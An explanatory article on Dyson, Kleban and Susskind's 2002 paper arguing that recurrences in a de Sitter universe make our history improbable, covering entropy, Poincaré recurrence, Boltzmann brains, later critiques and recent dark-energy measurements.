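# Dyson, Kleban and Susskind's "Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant"

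## Entropy, recurrences and the horizon of an accelerating universe

*Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* is a paper by the physicists Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind, posted on arXiv in August 2002 and published in the *Journal of High Energy Physics* that October. It concerns a universe with a cosmological constant, an unchanging energy density of empty space that makes the universe's expansion accelerate. They concluded that if each observer's surroundings in such a universe behave as a closed, finite quantum system, then almost every habitable world arises by chance from equilibrium, and extremely few of them have a history like ours. They took this as a reason to doubt that our universe has a true cosmological constant.

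Much of the reasoning is nineteenth-century statistical physics. The newer claim is that the universe, as any one observer can know it, has a finite number of states, so the old results about gases in boxes apply to it.

### Entropy and fluctuations

A gas's microstate is its exact state, down to the position and velocity of every molecule. Observers can't see the microstate. They measure a few large-scale properties, such as temperature and pressure, and an enormous number of microstates share the same values. A macrostate is the set of microstates that look alike at large scale, and its entropy S is the logarithm of their number (in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1), so a macrostate of entropy S has about e^S microstates. Entropy tends to rise because, as a gas moves from one microstate to another, it nearly always enters a larger macrostate. The largest macrostate is equilibrium,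 and once the gas reaches it, it stays there almost all the time.

A gas that has reached equilibrium stays there almost all the time, but it can leave by chance. Suppose that over a very long time the gas spends equal time in each microstate open to it, a property called ergodicity. If equilibrium has entropy S and some more orderly macrostate has entropy S', the gas spends about e^(S')/e^S of its time in the orderly one. The probability of finding such a fluctuation is therefore about e^(−ΔS), where ΔS = S − S' is the drop in entropy.

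For example, confining 100 molecules to the left half of a box halves the volume available to each. This cuts the number of microstates by a factor of 2^100 and the entropy by 100 × ln 2, or about 69. The probability of finding all the molecules there is therefore e^(−69), or roughly 10^(−30). If the molecules reshuffled completely once a second, an observer would wait about 4 × 10^22 years for this to happen. With ten molecules, the wait would be 17 minutes.

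### Recurrence

In 1890 the mathematician Henri Poincaré proved that such returns are certain for almost any isolated mechanical system whose positions and momenta have only a finite range. Given enough time, the system comes back as close as one likes to the state it started in.

Recurrences happen because the space of all possible combinations of position and momentum has a finite volume. The laws of mechanics move a small region around the present state through this space and distort its shape, but they leave its volume unchanged. A finite space cannot hold an unlimited number of separate regions of equal volume, so two of the region's later images must eventually overlap. They still overlap when both are run backwards until the earlier image is the original region again, which means that some states that left the region have returned to it.

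Quantum mechanics has a similar theorem, which requires discrete energy levels instead of a bounded range of motion. A quantum state is a sum of components, one for each energy the system can have, and each component only turns through an angle over time, at a rate set by its energy. The physicist Carroll wrote in *What if Time Really Exists?* (2008) that all a quantum state ever does is move in circles. The components are like clocks, each with a single hand that turns at its own steady speed. Two hands whose energies differ by ΔE come back into step after a time 2π/ΔE (with Planck's constant ħ set to 1), and any finite collection of hands will at some moment all be very near their starting positions. If the energy levels are discrete, a finite number of components make up nearly all of the state, so the state recurs. If the energies form a continuum, the speeds of two hands can be arbitrarily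 close, so the time they take to come back into step has no upper limit and the argument fails.

### Boltzmann's proposal and Eddington's reply

Poincaré remarked that, if the kinetic theory of heat was right, his recurrence theorem meant one would need only "a little patience" to see heat flow from a cold body to a warm one. Ernst Zermelo made this into an objection to Ludwig Boltzmann's statistical account of entropy, arguing that a quantity that must always rise cannot also keep returning to its old values. Boltzmann had more than one answer, as Carroll (2017) recounts in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*. One was that the universe, or a very large part of it, had started in a very improbable state. Physicists now believe something close to this, although it leaves the improbable start unexplained.

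Boltzmann's other answer did not require a special initial state. Perhaps the universe as a whole is in equilibrium and dead, and our surroundings are a fluctuation. In a large enough universe, even a very improbable fluctuation happens somewhere, and living things can only find themselves where one has happened. Bettini, in *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology*, traces the proposal to Boltzmann's letter in *Nature* in February 1895, which credited it to his former assistant Ignaz Schütz. Boltzmann repeated it as his own view in the dispute with Zermelo. The English physicist Samuel Tolver Preston had suggested something similar in 1879.

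In 1931 the astronomer Arthur Eddington pointed out the flaw in Boltzmann's proposal. Small fluctuations are exponentially more common than large ones, so if our world is a fluctuation, it should be no larger than our existence requires. Eddington argued that a universe containing mathematical physicists should always show the "maximum disorganization" that their existence allows. Suppose that, in the box of 100 molecules, an observer needs ten particular molecules to be in the left half and does not depend on the rest. When those ten are on the left, the other ninety are there too only about once in 10^27 times. An observer who looked beyond the ten should therefore expect disorder. We look beyond our own planet and find billions of orderly galaxies, which nobody should expect to see under Boltzmann's proposal.

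For seventy years this argument mainly served to refute an abandoned idea. Cosmologists had the big bang model, and a universe with a beginning and no limit on its size need not behave like a closed box. The cosmological constant gave them a reason to treat the universe as a closed box again.

### De Sitter space and its horizon

Matter thins out as the universe expands, but the energy density of a cosmological constant stays the same. Even a very small constant therefore eventually dominates the expansion, and distances then double at equal intervals. Galaxies beyond our own cluster move out of reach, stars burn out and black holes evaporate. This leaves de Sitter space, a nearly empty universe that expands exponentially.

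An observer in de Sitter space has a horizon at a distance R. Light emitted now from beyond R will never reach the observer, because the space between them grows too fast for light to cross. A larger cosmological constant means faster expansion and a smaller R. If the acceleration astronomers measure today comes from a true cosmological constant, R will settle at about 17 billion light years.

This horizon has thermal properties, as the surface of a black hole does. Dyson, Lindesay and Susskind (2002), in *Is There Really a de Sitter/CFT Duality*, a short paper that prepared the ground for the later one, give the two formulas that matter here. In units where ħ, the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k are all 1, an observer at rest in the middle of the patch measures a temperature

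T = 1/(2πR),

and the entropy is a quarter of the horizon's area divided by Newton's constant G:

S = 4πR²/4G = πR²/G.

For our universe the temperature is about 2 × 10^(−30) kelvin, far too low to detect but not zero, so even the emptiest future contains a trace of thermal radiation. The entropy is enormous but, more importantly, finite. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind put it at about 10^120, while later authors, including Carroll, use 10^122. The difference doesn't affect the argument, because every other entropy in it is smaller by many orders of magnitude.

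### One patch as a complete world

An observer's causal patch is the region that can both send signals to the observer and receive signals from them. In de Sitter space, it is the interior of the horizon. General relativity describes a great deal of space, perhaps an infinite amount, outside the patch. In that description, the universe is not a closed system because things leave the patch all the time. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind instead assume horizon complementarity, the idea that ordinary quantum mechanics applied to the causal patch alone completely describes the universe.

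Dyson, Kleban and Susskind took the idea from black holes. An object that falls into a black hole seems to take its information with it, and if the hole later evaporates into featureless radiation, the information is lost. Quantum mechanics forbids this because quantum evolution is unitary, meaning that distinct states stay distinct. In 1993 Susskind, Thorlacius and Uglum, in *The Stretched Horizon and Black Hole Complementarity*, proposed to keep quantum mechanics and give up the single description of inside and outside. They postulated that, to a distant observer, the hole is an ordinary quantum system with discrete energy levels, and the number of its states is the exponential of its entropy. To this observer, the horizon acts as a hot membrane that absorbs information, scrambles it and returns it in the radiation. Someone who falls through meets no membrane. The two accounts would conflict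 only for an observer who could see both sides of the horizon, and no such observer can exist because nobody who has gone in can report back.

The horizon of de Sitter space is very similar in structure to a black hole's, but it surrounds the observer instead of the hole. As with a black hole, nothing happens to a traveller who crosses it, according to the traveller. For the observer who stays behind, the traveller's information spreads over the hot horizon and may one day come back. In the observer's description, the patch therefore loses nothing and is a sealed cavity at a fixed temperature.

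For black holes, the analogy has strong support from string theory, especially in anti-de Sitter space, a universe with a negative cosmological constant. There, physicists have an equivalence between a theory with gravity and an ordinary quantum theory without it, in which a black hole corresponds to an ordinary hot system. Nobody had such a theory for de Sitter space in 2002. In *The Trouble with De Sitter Space*, a sequel from the end of that year, Goheer, Kleban and Susskind explicitly assume that one exists. Their best argument is that a small piece of a de Sitter horizon looks just like a small piece of a black hole's, so it is hard to see why only the black hole's horizon should have finite entropy.

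The recurrence theorem requires finite entropy. Entropy is in essence the logarithm of the number of states per unit of energy, so a continuum of energy levels would make it infinite, and finite entropy therefore implies discrete levels. The space of all possible quantum states (the Hilbert space) may still have infinitely many dimensions, as Goheer and colleagues note, provided that only finitely many levels lie below any given energy. The theorem then applies to the observer's entire world.

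### The box of gas

Dyson, Kleban and Susskind compare an accelerating universe with a sealed box of gas. The gas starts in one corner, rushes out, forms currents and eddies for a while, and settles to a uniform density. Someone who saw the box while the eddies lasted would see an arrow of time and could infer the orderly start. Once the gas has settled, only small ripples of density occur for a very long time. Larger ripples are rarer, and at immense intervals all the gas gathers in the corner again and the sequence repeats.

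In the cosmic version, the corner corresponds to inflation, a brief and very rapid early expansion that starts from very low entropy and leads to a hot big bang. The eddies correspond to the era of stars and galaxies, and the haze to empty de Sitter space with its faint radiation. The radiation and the horizon occasionally fluctuate. Given enough time, the field that drives inflation rises by chance to the value needed to start it again. A new big bang follows, then new galaxies and another slow return to empty de Sitter space.

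Making a universe's worth of matter from nearly nothing need not break the conservation of energy. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind found in a simplified model with two dimensions of space that, on a suitable definition, the energy of the patch is the same whatever it contains. Matter inside the patch makes the horizon slightly smaller, as if the matter were made from some of the horizon's microscopic constituents. A fluctuation therefore lowers the entropy without changing the energy, and the factor e^(−ΔS), where ΔS is the drop in entropy, determines how often it happens.

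Dyson, Lindesay and Susskind had already tested the long-term behaviour on a toy system. They used the energy levels of small random matrices to compute a correlation, which measures how strongly a quantity still reflects its initial value at a later time. In an infinite heat bath, the correlation would fade exponentially and never revive. In a system with 20 levels, it faded at first and then fluctuated without end, recovering to about half strength on time scales of a million units and to 70 per cent on scales of a hundred million. The intervals grew roughly in proportion to e^S. The system is far simpler than a universe, but the calculation shows that ordinary decay and eventual return can occur in the same system.

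An experimenter can set the initial conditions of a gas from outside by pushing it into a corner. Something similar is possible in anti-de Sitter space, which has an outer boundary through which energy can be sent in. The causal patch of de Sitter space has no such boundary, so Dyson, Kleban and Susskind held that a state out of equilibrium can arise there only through a large fluctuation. On this view the universe had no first moment, and infinitely many recurrences have occurred before any given date.

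### How long a new beginning takes

The waiting time follows from the fluctuation rule. If the patch spends a fraction e^(−(S − S')) of its time in some macrostate, and each visit lasts about one unit of time, then the visits come about

T_r ~ exp(S − S')

units apart. The energy levels lead to the same scale. A system of entropy S has levels about e^(−S) apart, and since two levels come back into step after 2π divided by their separation, the discreteness begins to show after a time of about e^S. This is the wait for a macrostate. A return to one exact microstate would take longer still, but a new big bang does not require it.

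Inflation begins with empty space at a very high energy density, which acts for a while like a huge cosmological constant. Its horizon is tiny, and by S = πR²/G so is its entropy, which the authors put at about 10^10. Subtracting 10^10 from 10^120 makes no visible difference, and the wait for a new start of inflation is

T_r ~ exp(10^120).

The formula gives no unit of time, and it doesn't need one because changing the unit barely changes the exponent. The present age of the universe is about 10^61 Planck times, the Planck time being the shortest interval that has a clear meaning in physics. Converting from Planck times to ages of the universe means dividing by 10^61, or about e^140, which lowers the exponent from 10^120 to 10^120 minus 140. For the same reason, it does not matter whether a visit to the inflationary state lasts a microsecond or a billion years.

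Dyson, Kleban and Susskind did not see the long wait as an objection to the picture. They wrote that dismissing such times as unphysical may be a symptom of "extreme temporal provincialism", and nobody is around to notice the dead intervals. They were troubled that smaller fluctuations can also produce habitable worlds, and do so far more often.

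## Why the paper finds our history improbable

*Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* ends with three assumptions. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind thought that anyone who accepts them must accept the conclusion too:

- The universe has a fundamental cosmological constant.
- Holography and complementarity apply to de Sitter space.
- Time evolution is unitary.

A fundamental cosmological constant makes both the acceleration and the horizon permanent. According to the holographic principle, the area of a region's boundary limits the entropy inside it, so the entropy of the causal patch can't exceed the de Sitter value of about 10^120. Under complementarity, the patch is a closed system. Its evolution is unitary, so a set of states keeps the same number of members however long it evolves.

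### Counting the histories

Dyson, Kleban and Susskind estimate the entropy of the observable matter in today's universe at about 10^100, so about exp(10^100) microstates look like our universe at large scale, with the same galaxies and background radiation. They then ask how many of these microstates have the past that cosmologists describe, with inflation near the beginning.

Inflation starts with an entropy of about 10^10, so it has about exp(10^10) possible starting states. Each of them evolves into exactly one present state, and no two evolve into the same one. After nearly 14 billion years there are still only exp(10^10) of them. The share of look-alike states with an inflationary past is therefore at most

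exp(10^10) / exp(10^100) = exp(10^10 − 10^100) ≈ exp(−10^100).

This is consistent with the growth of entropy since the big bang, because entropy counts every microstate in a macrostate, including those that the actual history could never have reached. Suppose that 100 molecules spread from the left half of a box to fill the whole box. The gas now belongs to a macrostate with 2^100 times as many microstates, but the number of states it could actually be in has not grown, so these make up one in 2^100 of all the states that look uniform. If someone reversed every molecule's velocity, the gas in one of these rare states would run back into the left half, while in nearly all the others it would stay spread out.

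The same test applies to a universe. A typical look-alike state, run backward, eventually dissolves into the thermal radiation of empty de Sitter space instead of leading to a hot big bang. Played forward, the same history starts from what looks like equilibrium, and chance motions then assemble a world full of galaxies. Almost every such history is so unstable that changing just a few particles at the start leads to a completely different state, much as nudging one molecule would keep the gas from returning to its corner.

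This instability does not make accidental worlds any rarer as a group. A small disturbance makes one suitable starting state unsuitable but makes some unsuitable state suitable, so the number of suitable states stays at about exp(10^100) out of exp(10^120). If the patch spends equal time in all its states, it comes to look like our universe about once every exp(10^120 − 10^100) units of time and starts to inflate about once every exp(10^120 − 10^10) units. Both waits round to exp(10^120), but the second is longer by a factor of about exp(10^100), so roughly that many accidental copies of our world appear for each one that inflation produces.

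### A universe at ten degrees

The inhabitants of an exact copy of our world would observe just what we do, so living in a copy would give them no evidence against the theory. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind therefore considered the even more numerous worlds that could support life but look different from ours.

As an example, Dyson, Kleban and Susskind imagined a universe in which the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the big bang, is at 10 degrees above absolute zero instead of today's 2.7. Almost everything else is unchanged, including the abundances of the chemical elements. They took the energy for the extra radiation from a small part of the matter. The energy of thermal radiation grows as the fourth power of its temperature, so the background would need about 190 times its present energy, but it has so little today that about 3 per cent of the matter would be enough.

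The entropy of the radiation grows as the cube of its temperature:

(10 / 2.7)³ ≈ 51.

The warmer universe has about 50 S_γ more entropy than ours, where S_γ is the entropy of the photons now, so its macrostate has about exp(50 S_γ) times as many microstates. For the observable universe, S_γ is roughly 10^89, which makes this factor about exp(5 × 10^90).

No ordinary history leads to such a warm universe. The early universe would have contained much more heat for the same amount of matter, and the heat would have destroyed fragile nuclei that the example leaves intact. But the state of this warm universe breaks no law of physics. Run backward in time, it too reaches a state that looks thermal, and that thermal state must lead forward to the warm universe. A long series of lucky accidents has to assemble the nuclei and protect them along the way. Each such history is extraordinarily unlikely,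 but there are so many that together they far outnumber the histories without such accidents.

An observer in a recurring universe should therefore expect a warmer sky than ours and an amount of helium that no calculation can explain. Instead, we measure a sky temperature of 2.7 kelvin and find about as much helium as the standard big bang theory predicts. Eddington made the same kind of objection to Boltzmann, but he cited the general orderliness of the stars rather than a measured temperature. The argument assumes that we should expect to be typical observers, a premise that Page and Carroll later examined.

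Dyson, Kleban and Susskind drew their argument as a map of phase space, the space of all the patch's possible states. Nearly all of the map is "dead de Sitter", empty except for thermal radiation. A tiny region contains the habitable states, those with complex structures such as stars and galaxies. A very small part of that region looks like our universe, and the region of inflationary starting states is smaller still. Paths from the inflationary region nearly always lead straight into the look-alike region, where they spread out like the holes in a sponge without taking up more volume. Almost every other path into the look-alike region comes from the dead region. A path in the dead region stays there nearly all the time. It occasionally enters the habitable region, much more rarely the look-alike part of it, and almost never the inflationary region.

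### Ways to avoid the conclusion

The problem would remain even if an unknown agent had started the universe in the low-entropy state that inflation needs. Even if a de Sitter patch had an outer boundary through which the agent could do this, the recurrences would continue afterwards. An endless series of accidental worlds would follow the one normal history that the agent guaranteed, and those worlds would contain nearly all the observers.

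The count also assumes ergodicity, meaning that the patch eventually visits all kinds of states. Histories that pass through inflation might instead stay within a limited part of phase space and rarely or never reach the miraculous states. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind thought this very unlikely, since almost any large, finite system reaches equilibrium if left alone for long enough. The exceptions they allowed are integrable systems, which obey so many conservation laws that their motion stays orderly forever. Even if the universe were not ergodic, much the same puzzle would remain, because only a tiny fraction of all possible histories pass through inflation and we would still have to explain why ours is one of them.

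A third possibility is that some unknown feature of physics gives extra weight to recurrences that begin with inflation. It would have to compensate for a factor of about exp(10^100), and Dyson, Kleban and Susskind had no idea what it could be. Albrecht and Sorbo later proposed a different way of counting that favours inflation.

Giving up complementarity is more drastic. If ordinary quantum mechanics does not describe a causal patch, the patch need not be a closed system, and the recurrence theorem need not apply to it. But Dyson, Kleban and Susskind called whatever would replace ordinary quantum mechanics "a complete mystery".

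Dyson, Kleban and Susskind preferred to give up the cosmological constant, writing that "perhaps the only reasonable conclusion" is that our world does not have a true one. The "perhaps" is justified, because the count shows that the assumptions conflict with what we see but not which of them is false. They kept the two assumptions that came from quantum theory and black holes, and gave up an interpretation of astronomical data that were then only four years old.

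### What the measurements show

Those data showed that the expansion is accelerating. Astronomers call the cause dark energy, and a cosmological constant is its simplest form. They describe it by a number w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. For a cosmological constant, w is always −1. To look for change, they usually fit the formula

w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and w_a = 0.

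The strongest evidence that dark energy changes comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred distance between galaxies, which astronomers use as a ruler to trace the expansion. In 2025 the DESI team combined its second data release with measurements of the microwave background and found a preference for changing dark energy of 3.1 sigma (standard deviations). If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a deviation this large about once in 500 times. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports a preference of between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the sample, after the team added exploding stars (supernovae), which astronomers also use to measure distance.

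The evidence has weakened slightly since then. The 4.2 sigma figure came from the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae, and it fell to 3.2 after astronomers recalibrated that sample. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, August 2026) adds a more precise measurement of the expansion about 11 billion years ago, using hydrogen that absorbed light from distant quasars. The preference for changing dark energy is now 2.7 sigma without supernovae and 3.0 to 3.5 sigma with them. The new measurement by itself agrees well with a cosmological constant and differs by about 2 sigma from the best-fitting model of changing dark energy.

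Other analyses from 2026 give similar results. *Supernovae Unite* merges two large samples into one of 2,884 supernovae and finds 3.3 sigma. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* uses the Dark Energy Survey's final data and finds 2.3 to 3.2 sigma when it leaves out any one type of measurement. *SPT-3G D1* uses background data that include new South Pole Telescope maps and reports less than 3 sigma for two of the three main supernova samples.

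Physicists normally require 5 sigma before they claim a discovery. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, point out that 3.2 sigma corresponds to odds of only about five to one in favour of changing dark energy. They also find it suspicious that fits with an unchanging w give a value so close to −1, about −0.97. In the changing models, w was below −1 in the past, so the density of dark energy rose as space expanded, which the simplest theories do not allow. However, a cosmological constant does not fit all the distance measurements at once unless one of them has an undiscovered error, and their verdict is "Not Proven".

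### Why changing dark energy would not settle the matter

Lahav and Shah calculate that if the best-fitting formula held for ever, matter would dominate the expansion again in about six billion years and the expansion rate would then fall towards zero. Contrary to what the 2002 argument assumes, the universe would not approach de Sitter space, and no permanent horizon would limit its entropy. However, astronomers chose the formula as a convenient summary of the past, and it is a poor guide to the distant future.

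Dyson, Kleban and Susskind used "cosmological constant" to mean the true minimum of the vacuum energy, the lowest value that the energy of empty space can reach. They used today's dark energy only as an illustration. If dark energy comes from a field whose energy is slowly falling, astronomers would see it change. But if the field's minimum energy is above zero, the field eventually settles there, and the universe still ends as de Sitter space.

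The entropy of de Sitter space is inversely proportional to its vacuum energy, so if dark energy settled at a tenth of its present density, the maximum entropy would rise from 10^120 to 10^121. The count would become slightly worse. Recurrences would take longer, and accidental worlds would still far outnumber inflationary ones. The argument's first assumption fails only if the minimum energy is zero or negative. A perfectly steady w of −1 would not prove the assumption either, because the present vacuum could still decay to one of lower energy.

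### Finite entropy against symmetry

In December 2002 Goheer and colleagues proved that a patch with finite entropy cannot have the full symmetry of de Sitter space. This is a different problem, which does not depend on observers or on what counts as habitable.

In general relativity, de Sitter space looks the same from every place, at every moment and to every freely falling observer. In a simplified model with two dimensions of space, all its symmetries come from six basic transformations: three rotations and three boosts (changes of velocity). One rotation turns the causal patch around its observer, and one boost moves the patch forward in time. The other four lead to a different observer's patch, so a theory of one patch cannot express them. Goheer and colleagues therefore used a pair of patches on opposite sides of the universe, linked so that each one alone looks thermal.

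Let H be the operator that moves this pair through time, and let L be the sum of a certain rotation and a certain boost that both lead out of the patch. The symmetry of de Sitter space requires

HL − LH = iL.

From this it follows that the transformation e^(iL), followed through time, becomes

e^(iL·e^(−t)).

As the time t increases, the exponent shrinks towards zero, so the transformation gets closer to changing nothing. For a state that e^(iL) does change, let F(t) be the overlap between the original state and the transformed one, with F = 1 if they are identical. F starts below 1 in size, and under the symmetry it must approach 1 and stay there.

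If the entropy is finite, F cannot settle at 1. The energy levels are then discrete, so F is a sum of terms whose phases rotate at fixed rates, as in the quantum recurrence theorem. Such a sum repeatedly returns close to its starting value. So either the entropy is infinite or the symmetry is not exact.

Infinite entropy would remove the basis for recurrences, but Goheer and colleagues thought it implausible by analogy with black holes. The alternative is that different patches have slightly different energy levels. The physicist Stephen Shenker suggested to them that whatever makes the levels discrete also breaks the symmetry. The symmetry breaking would then be about as small as the gap between levels, and would matter only on the time scale of the recurrences.

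The 2002 argument therefore depends on the patch lasting for times over which the classical picture of de Sitter space fails. Goheer and colleagues speculated that no universe can behave like ideal de Sitter space for so long, perhaps because it always decays first. In a revised version of their paper, they added a string theory calculation in which it does decay first. If that holds in general, a true cosmological constant in the sense of the 2002 paper cannot exist, even if dark energy looks steady today.

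## Albrecht and Sorbo's recalculation, and doubts that recurrences occur

Before 2002, most cosmologists thought inflation was an easy way for a universe to begin, because it needs only a tiny region in the right state and produces everything else from that. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind's count implied that it was the hardest way. In *Can the universe afford inflation?* (2004), Albrecht and Sorbo looked for the step in their argument that reversed the usual view. They kept the fluctuating patch but counted differently, and found that inflation was the favoured route to a universe like ours.

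They write the 2002 rule as

P = e^(S_F − S_Λ),

where S_Λ is the entropy of de Sitter equilibrium and S_F is the lowest entropy the patch reaches during the fluctuation. They then compare inflation with a hot big bang that fluctuates into existence directly. Inflation starts with an entropy of about 10^10 and the plain big bang with about 10^85, so the rule makes inflation less likely by a factor of about e^(10^85).

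### What a small fluctuation leaves undisturbed

To find the cause, Albrecht and Sorbo imagine a large box of thermal radiation at room temperature. All the radiation in one cubic centimetre happens to squeeze into a cubic millimetre in the corner. It would be much rarer for the radiation in two cubic centimetres to squeeze into the same space, because twice as much radiation would have to leave equilibrium. They put the entropy of a cubic centimetre of this radiation at about 5 × 10^8, so the smaller fluctuation is more likely by a factor of e^(5×10^8). A fluctuation's probability depends on the entropy of the whole box, and a small fluctuation leaves nearly all of the box undisturbed.

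By this reasoning inflation should start easily, since everything outside the tiny inflating region can stay in equilibrium. The causal-patch rule excludes any such outside. An inflating region has its own horizon, and under complementarity the space within that horizon is the entire universe for an observer inside it. The entropy of the whole system therefore drops to 10^10.

A big bang without inflation forms no such horizon, so Albrecht and Sorbo treat it as a lump of matter inside the larger patch. From far away, the lump has the gravity of a black hole. Its mass shrinks the de Sitter horizon slightly, and the total entropy becomes about

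S_Λ − √(S_Λ S) + S,

where S is the entropy of the lump. The square root is the entropy that the surroundings lose, and it far exceeds the S that the lump adds. This already reverses one of the 2002 results. A universe with a warmer sky has more entropy of its own, but it takes more of the patch out of equilibrium, so it is now less likely than ours.

For inflation, Albrecht and Sorbo calculate the odds of a particular process. A small seed of matter fluctuates out of the thermal radiation and then tunnels into an inflating state, which means that it crosses a barrier that classical physics would not let it cross. Making the seed costs an entropy of √(S_Λ S_seed), where S_seed is the entropy of a black hole with the seed's mass. The tunnelling adds a cost of only about 10^10, which is negligible for any seed they consider realistic. Lighter seeds are cheaper, so inflation beats the plain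 big bang by a factor of about

exp(√(S_Λ S_BB)),

where S_BB is the plain big bang's entropy of 10^85. If S_Λ is 10^120, this is roughly exp(10^102.5).

The calculation assumes that the wall around the inflating region is thin and that standard approximations to quantum gravity still work for very light seeds. Albrecht and Sorbo expect both assumptions to fail at some point, so they apply the formula only down to a smallest seed, with S_seed between 1 and 10^5, and the choice of value hardly affects the result.

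The conflict with holography is more serious. Albrecht and Sorbo's method describes the inflating region and its surroundings as parts of one larger system, whereas the causal-patch rule treats them as two descriptions of the same thing. Albrecht and Sorbo acknowledge the strong theoretical basis of the 2002 method and leave open whether one of the two methods is wrong or more careful versions would agree. Their result therefore shows how much depends on the causal-patch rule but gives no independent reason to reject it.

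### The Boltzmann brain

If small fluctuations are so much more likely than large ones, an even smaller one should be more likely than the plain big bang. Albrecht and Sorbo concluded that the most likely fluctuation consistent with everything you know is just your brain, with false memories of astronomical data, forming out of chaos and immediately dissolving again. They took the name "Boltzmann's Brain" and the paradox from earlier discussions. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind had written about habitable universes, and Carroll credits Albrecht and Sorbo with connecting that argument to Boltzmann brains.

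Carroll describes how such a brain would form in de Sitter space. The radiation there is normally far too cold to produce matter, but very rarely a few energetic photons collide and create particles. More rarely still, enough particles appear close together to assemble into something large. The assembly would usually be slow, because it is the reverse of how a brain left in empty space would freeze and fall apart.

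The cost follows from the temperature. Each photon in the radiation carries an energy of about T and an entropy of about 1, so making a brain of mass M uses up an entropy of

ΔS ≈ M/T.

Carroll assumes that a brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, which weigh about a gram. At the temperature of our future de Sitter space, a fluctuation that produces such a brain lowers the entropy by about 10^66.

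In Albrecht and Sorbo's formula, the probability of forming a seed of inflation falls exponentially with √(S_Λ S_seed). A black hole of mass M has a radius of 2GM, and with the horizon entropy and temperature given earlier, this exponent is exactly the seed's mass divided by T. The same formula applies to a brain, so the lighter of the two forms more often. Their heaviest cutoff, S_seed = 10^5, corresponds to a seed of about two milligrams and an exponent of about 10^62.5, or 10^63.5 if S_Λ is 10^122. The exponent for a one-gram brain is 10^66, so inflation would start more often than a single brain appears, by a factor of about exp(10^66). This numerical comparison combines Carroll's estimate with Albrecht and Sorbo's formula and is in neither paper. Lloyd (2016), in *Decoherent histories approach to the cosmological measure problem*, reaches the same conclusion in general terms: ordinary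 brains predominate if restarting inflation takes less energy than making a brain.

Under the 2002 rule, starting inflation requires the patch to lose nearly all of its entropy of 10^120, so a lone brain is far more likely to form. Albrecht and Sorbo knew of no idea except inflation that could remove the paradox, and inflation can do so only if it is the more likely way for brains to form. One inflated region contains a great many brains, so the entropy reduction is shared among them, and those brains come with bodies, companions and planets. Carroll, writing 13 years later, still accepted the 2002 ordering. He held that, from equilibrium, a single brain is enormously more likely than a return to the state of our early universe.

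### Could anyone observe a recurrence?

Banks, Fischler and Paban (2002) questioned the fluctuations themselves. In *Recurrent Nightmares?*, they argued that no measurement could confirm a recurrence, because every instrument would fail long before one happened.

A measuring device needs a pointer, a large-scale feature that records the result and stays in place. Any finite pointer eventually jumps to another position through quantum tunnelling, and the time before this happens grows exponentially with the device's entropy. An experimenter in an infinite universe could always build a larger device, but in de Sitter space a heavy device disturbs the experiment with its gravity unless it is far away, and the horizon limits that distance. The device's entropy is also limited to about R^(3/2), where R is its size in Planck lengths, because a device with more entropy would collapse into a black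 hole.

Our horizon will be roughly 10^60 Planck lengths away. Even a device of that size would have an entropy of only about 10^90, so its pointer would last about e^(10^90), far less than the e^(10^120) needed for a recurrence. Banks and colleagues concluded that the recurrences have no operational meaning. They added that many different Hamiltonians (the operator that sets a system's energy levels and moves it through time) would give the same results for every measurement anyone could make. On their view, a theory of de Sitter space is not unique, and its predictions about recurrence times do not concern anything observable.

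They made an exception for the microscopic states of the horizon, which hold most of the entropy. Nobody knows how to build an instrument from these states. Their limit also allows Boltzmann brains, since the wait for one is about e^(10^66), well within the limit of e^(10^90).

In August 2026, Sidan A, Banks and Fischler's *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* renewed the argument with much shorter time limits. The most durable objects in our universe's future are clusters of galaxies, and even the largest known superclusters will collapse into black holes within about 10^20 to 10^30 years. A smaller detector cannot stay at the centre of its patch indefinitely, because random pushes from the horizon's radiation eventually make it drift away. No real clock therefore measures the time that appears in the recurrence theorem.

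They also dispute that the patch has a constant Hamiltonian. In general relativity, moving the patch forward in time is a change of coordinates, and de Sitter space has no outer boundary where physicists could define a true energy. If the Hamiltonian keeps changing, the phases of the quantum state no longer advance at steady rates, and nothing guarantees that they will line up again. In a model by Sidan A and colleagues, the Hamiltonian changes at random while the entropy stays finite, and no recurrences occur.

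But Carroll points out that Boltzmann brains need only ergodicity, not recurrences, and a randomly changing Hamiltonian would not obviously stop the patch from exploring its states. Another part of the 2026 model avoids this difficulty by placing each de Sitter region inside a black hole in a much larger universe, where the region dissolves into its surroundings long before any recurrence. Nobody inside the region could tell in advance that this would happen, so the model offers a possible solution but doesn't show that it applies to our universe.

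The measurement argument also has a weakness, because the 2002 count matters even if nobody witnesses a recurrence. The count concerns observers who live briefly and see only their own surroundings. Albrecht and Sorbo replied in a note that a theory can be valid even if no measurement within it lasts for ever. Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani (2026), in *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*, likewise see no reason to exclude fluctuated observers from the count just because their instruments are finite. They concede that a closer analysis of measurement might show that a true observer requires a larger fluctuation than M/T suggests.

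### Does anything happen in a vacuum?

Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, argued that under certain conditions the brains never form at all. They thought that physicists had been using the word "fluctuation" for three different things:

- A Boltzmann fluctuation is a real change, as when the moving molecules of a gas happen to gather in a corner.
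- A measurement-induced fluctuation is the scatter in the results when someone measures a quantum system repeatedly.
- A vacuum fluctuation is the spread of possible values that a quantum system has even when nothing about it changes.

The vacuum of de Sitter space is a stationary state, in which nothing observable changes with time. In the clock analogy, it is a single hand, whose angle means nothing without another hand to compare it with. Unlike a gas in equilibrium, which looks unchanging while its molecules keep moving, the de Sitter vacuum has no hidden motion.

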